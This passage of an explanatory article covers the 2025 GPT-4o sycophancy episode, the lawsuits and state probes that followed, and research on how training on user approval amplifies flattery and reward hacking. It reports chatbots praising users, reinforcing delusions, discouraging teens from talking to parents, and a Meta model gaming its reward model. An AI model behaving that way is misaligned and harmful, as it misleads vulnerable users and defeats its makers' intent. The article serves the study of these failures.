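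Low usage may not have been the only reason. According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. That count alone does not show that GPT-4o was worse than other models, since it was the default in the most popular chatbot for much of the period. Other users said it had helped them, including a man who said it had talked him out of suicide.

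### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least for GPT-5. It also went further on mental health, an issue it had acknowledged in May 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. That month, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania.

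The promised choice of personalities arrived with GPT-5. Çıtak (2025), in *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy*, reported four new options. They give users more control, but someone who wants constant agreement can presumably use them to get more of it.

OpenAI has become better at announcing small changes but has not fully kept its word. Its release notes now cover quite minor adjustments, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teasers like "You'll never believe…" in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had also promised to explain known limitations, and it did so for a voice update in June 2025, but its 2026 notes on tone changes list none.

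It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would now block a launch over personality. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, after automated monitoring found more content flags, but that version had already been in use for several days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. OpenAI introduced those tests because the model could hack and act alone, so they don't show that it would stop a model that was merely flattering. The release notes don't mention the opt-in "alpha" phase either, though OpenAI had promised it only in some cases.

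OpenAI still uses people's preferences. The GPT-5 system card says that the system that picks a model for each question learns partly from which responses users prefer. That is a narrower use than rewarding the chatbot itself for approval. OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight user ratings now have in training its models.

No published 2026 score appears to be directly comparable with GPT-4o's 0.145. OpenAI tested Astra for emotional reliance among users under 18 and found it better than its predecessor, but emotional reliance is a different problem from flattery. OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the tests and graders change. Anthropic describes sycophancy in its 2026 model Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over the company's own Sonnet 4.6.

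### Lawsuits and state investigations

By February 2026, OpenAI faced at least 13 private lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. A California judge ruled that month to consolidate them. Lawyers for the victims allege that OpenAI put engagement and long conversations ahead of safety. After the parents of a California teenager filed one of the earlier suits in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

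On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 state attorneys general. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that the subpoena demands records on sycophancy, user retention, health data and the treatment of minors, among other subjects. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously.

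In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people, according to the Associated Press report *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also called for policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company".

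The news coverage does not show that any of these filings cites the April update. Levy never mentions the update, and Tech Times describes the rollback as background but does not say the subpoena mentions it.

A complaint is also written to win a case. Lawyers choose the most damaging passages from what may be thousands of messages, and OpenAI can respond with context the complaint left out. To blame the April update in particular, a plaintiff would also need to show that the harmful messages were sent during the few days it was live. The argument that OpenAI rewarded engagement over a longer period does not depend on those dates. The records on retention and sycophancy that the attorneys general have demanded are more directly relevant to that argument.

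## Whether the episode shows an alignment failure

An alignment failure occurs when a model behaves as its training rewarded instead of as its makers intended. Scoring an unwanted behavior well during training is enough to cause this, because the model then does it more often, even without a secret plan.

The April 25 update meets half of that definition, because OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out flattery and the update flattered people anyway. The other half is less certain because it depends on OpenAI's tentative explanation that rewarding good user ratings contributed to the flattery. John Pressman, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, objected that OpenAI had given too little detail to tell "a deployment booboo" from "a five alarm fire".

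Whether the episode shows an alignment failure also depends on what OpenAI wanted. The company had forbidden flattery, but it also wanted people to come back more often, and in its A/B test they did. If engagement was the real aim, the model did roughly what its makers wanted, to the detriment of users. The episode would then show a failure of OpenAI's priorities more than of alignment.

The Verge's four stories reported the harm and OpenAI's process but did not argue about whether the episode showed an alignment failure, which is reasonable for short news items. That debate took place mostly on blogs and X.

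### The positions taken in 2025

Mowshowitz was among the most alarmed. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) quotes his view that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement" and on a path to "increasingly misaligned models". In his post-mortem, he suggests that a model rewarded often enough for flattery may develop a general drive toward such behavior, which would be very hard to train out. He argues similarly that the better a model gets at finding ways to cheat on coding tasks, and the more tasks it trains on, the more likely some of them are to reward cheating.

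Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, wrote that a model rewarded on math problems might "cheat" without doing much damage, but one rewarded on user metrics "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. Goedecke's *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, which borrows a term for interfaces designed to manipulate users, argues that flattery follows from training models to win thumbs-ups and votes.

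Steven Adler warned that training a model against flattery might teach it to avoid only the obvious kind. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Fortune that fully fixing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models, "rather than a quick fix".

The journalist Kelsey Piper compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won Coca-Cola's taste tests and then annoyed its customers. People can prefer a sweeter drink after one sip but find a whole can too sweet. Piper suggested that people similarly prefer a flattering answer in a single comparison but find constant flattery grating.

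OpenAI treated the episode as a failure in testing and in how it weighted its signals, both of which a better process could fix. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2025) also interpreted it as a blind spot in evaluation.

### Where the positions conflict

Many of these views are compatible. Piper's comparison explains why OpenAI's tests could look good, as OpenAI says they did. Adler praised OpenAI for admitting that it had no sycophancy test and hoped it would now test every goal in the Model Spec. Even Mowshowitz thought it was good news that the mistakes were so basic, because OpenAI could fix them and had a commercial reason to, but he doesn't expect such fixes to hold once models are far more capable.

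Piper disagrees with Mowshowitz and Shear about whether users will correct the problem. If Piper is right, flattery eventually drives people away, so a longer trial would expose it and a company that wants loyal customers will avoid it. Mowshowitz and Shear expect a model trained on approval to get better at winning it. The evidence from 2025 is mixed. Users complained within days, which fits Piper's view, but many others missed GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it that August, after months of daily use. Perhaps some people tire of a flattering chatbot and others don't, in which case we could learn little about either group from an average over both.

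They also disagree about whether user ratings belong in the reward. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to keep thumbs data out of training and use it only to assess models. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would make the signal slower and probably better, but it would still reward a form of user approval.

Later research is relevant to both disputes. It can show what training on approval tends to do, but none of the researchers had OpenAI's training data, so they can't establish how such training affected the April 2025 update.

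### When training makes a model more agreeable

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a condition under which training increases sycophancy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually scores answers with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers.

The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. Let r be the answer's reward, and let β (beta) measure how hard training pushes toward high rewards. In the idealized case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rate of agreement therefore changes by:

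Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and Z is the average of e^(βr). Both are calculated over the answers the model gave before this training. So agreement becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr). When training changes the model only slightly, agreement rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

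The table applies the formula to invented numbers, assuming that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another.

| Agreement before training | Reward for agreeing | Agreement after, β = 1 | Agreement after, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 point higher | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | 1 point lower | 8% | 3% |
| 1% | 1 point higher | 3% | 7% |

The first two rows differ only in which kind of answer receives more reward. A new signal that shifts the higher reward from correction to agreement would therefore reverse the direction of training, which fits OpenAI's account of a weakened primary signal. In the third row, the model rarely agreed with false beliefs to begin with, so training has less agreement to amplify.

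The averages can be misleading when training optimizes strongly for reward, because e^(βr) grows so quickly that a few answers that agree with the user and have extremely high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters, and find that raters can prefer agreement most of the time without teaching the reward model to favor it. The effect depends on the average of the log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth. It wins about 54% of votes overall, yet the average log-odds is slightly negative (about −0.1), because the large loss in the tenth pairing outweighs the small wins in the other nine. A finding that users generally like agreement would therefore not be enough to show that OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data taught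 the reward model to favor it.

The team took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, the result counts against the idea that training on human preferences always makes a model sycophantic.

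The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Its formula gives the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the table's first row, the penalty would be exactly one point, which returns the rate to 20%. The team proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not train a model with it. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the team warns that a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes. This is close to Adler's worry, because if the detector catches gushing praise but misses a quiet failure to object, training will favor that failure.

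The team conjectures that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. This applies closely to ChatGPT, where users give a thumbs up or down to answers to their own prompts. But the team did not test the conjecture, and its analysis of raters assumes they compare two answers, whereas ChatGPT's thumbs rate one at a time. The covariance formula applies to any reward and any behavior, including flattery. To apply it here, OpenAI would measure whether flattering answers earned more total reward under the new mix of signals.

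### What Meta found when it tried thumbs data

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions, starting from Llama 3.1. The goal was engagement, which was measured in week-long A/B tests as breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much those people used them). Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch improved on the previous one.

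The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. The team also trained predictors of what users would do, including whether they would give a message a thumbs-up. In a small study, the thumbs-up predictor mostly agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. The team nevertheless judged such predictors unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for these reasons:

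- Users often ignore the button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it when they get a concrete answer. The predictor therefore favors long answers over questions.
- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The predictor learns to reward them. The team calls this flattery and says it reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.
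- The ratio of positive to negative ratings depends on the activity, such as romantic role-play or making images. The predictor can score the activity instead of the answer.
- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest answer.

The second reason suggests that thumbs data could produce flattery even if nobody especially enjoys it, because pleasantries and thumbs-ups might occur at the same point in a conversation. However, a polite "good night" is very different from telling someone they are a prophet, and the paper gives no measurements for any of the four biases.

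V12 shows what can happen when a team optimizes a learned reward too heavily. A reward model trained on user conversations rated V12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, favored V12 only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that V12 had learned to score well with the first reward model in ways that did not appeal to people.

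Nie and colleagues now try to keep that preference rate below 65%, ideally at about 60%, and treat a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning. They still use the thumbs-up predictor, but only to help rank candidate answers. They then train the next model to imitate the best ones. This approach is a compromise between OpenAI's position and Mowshowitz's. Nie and colleagues do not say that V12 was trained directly on thumbs-ups, so its failure is better evidence about overusing a learned reward than about the thumbs-up button.

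Meta caught V12 because engagement fell, but OpenAI's update raised engagement and would probably have passed the same test. Meta's other warning sign, a disagreement between its two reward models, might have worked better. OpenAI had a similar disagreement, with users liking the new model while the company's Model Behavior team objected to it.

### Approval and benefit

Meta's test could detect a gap between predicted approval and engagement, but not one between engagement and what is good for the user. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring that second gap. In the study, 24 undergraduates tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with one that corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the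 agreeing one. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful, and 71% did not notice the difference in sycophancy.

The sample is small, and the researchers instructed one chatbot to agree with mistakes, so the experiment cannot show how much harm the April update did. But it does show why a thumbs-up is weak evidence of good help. A student who has just had a wrong idea confirmed has no reason to click thumbs-down. Students sensed that they had improved the program more with the correcting chatbot, even though they didn't rate that chatbot as more helpful. This is encouraging for OpenAI's plan to look at longer-term satisfaction, since asking people later whether a task went well may work better than asking whether they liked the answer.

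That won't help much when nobody finds out how the task went. Willison quotes figures Anthropic reported in 2026, which show that its chatbot Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both higher than its general rate. Users may never learn that the advice they got on these subjects was poor.

Sycophantic answers also harm people who never rate them. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, said that after the April update he received at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email as usual, though he called this purely anecdotal. ChatGPT had presumably praised the senders' work.

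The students' failure to notice also complicates Piper's comparison to New Coke. People rejected New Coke because they could taste the difference, and the April update's flattery was so crude that users were mocking it within a day. A model that only fails to correct users would be much less likely to provoke a backlash.

### Other sources of agreement

Removing thumbs data may not eliminate sycophancy, because it can have other sources. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for sycophancy at three points in how companies build and run chatbots. In three sets of human preference data, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised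 inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

The second result supports OpenAI's statement that memory can make sycophancy worse, although the profiles were synthetic and memory in ChatGPT works differently. The first result makes it harder to blame human preferences in general, but it is based on averages, and the datasets differed widely. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in a dataset built to study the values of people in five countries. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would predict this difference, though the datasets also differ in many other ways. The team audited this data but did not train a model on it.

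Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing human raters with written rules or AI judges. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can reward agreement too. They had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions were to reward answers that avoid correcting the user. A small model trained on instructions that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the team had picked values likely to produce it. Still, a company that stopped using thumbs data could bring back some of the flattery with a rule about being supportive.

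*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support to OpenAI's view that process changes can fix the problem. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In ChatGPT's ordinary interface, harmful behavior, such as praising the user or reinforcing a delusion, was about three times as frequent per turn with GPT-4o as with GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The tests took place in October 2025, so they covered a version of GPT-4o in use after the rollback, not the April 25 update.

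The same audit found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through OpenAI's developer API as in the ChatGPT interface, although OpenAI offered that API version for evaluating ChatGPT's behavior. Sending a test prompt to the API fifty times in April 2025 would therefore have measured the API version more accurately than the ChatGPT most people used. GPT-5's API version showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behavior in August, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. A company that promises to test for sycophancy before each launch would need to test the product people use and repeat the tests after it changes.
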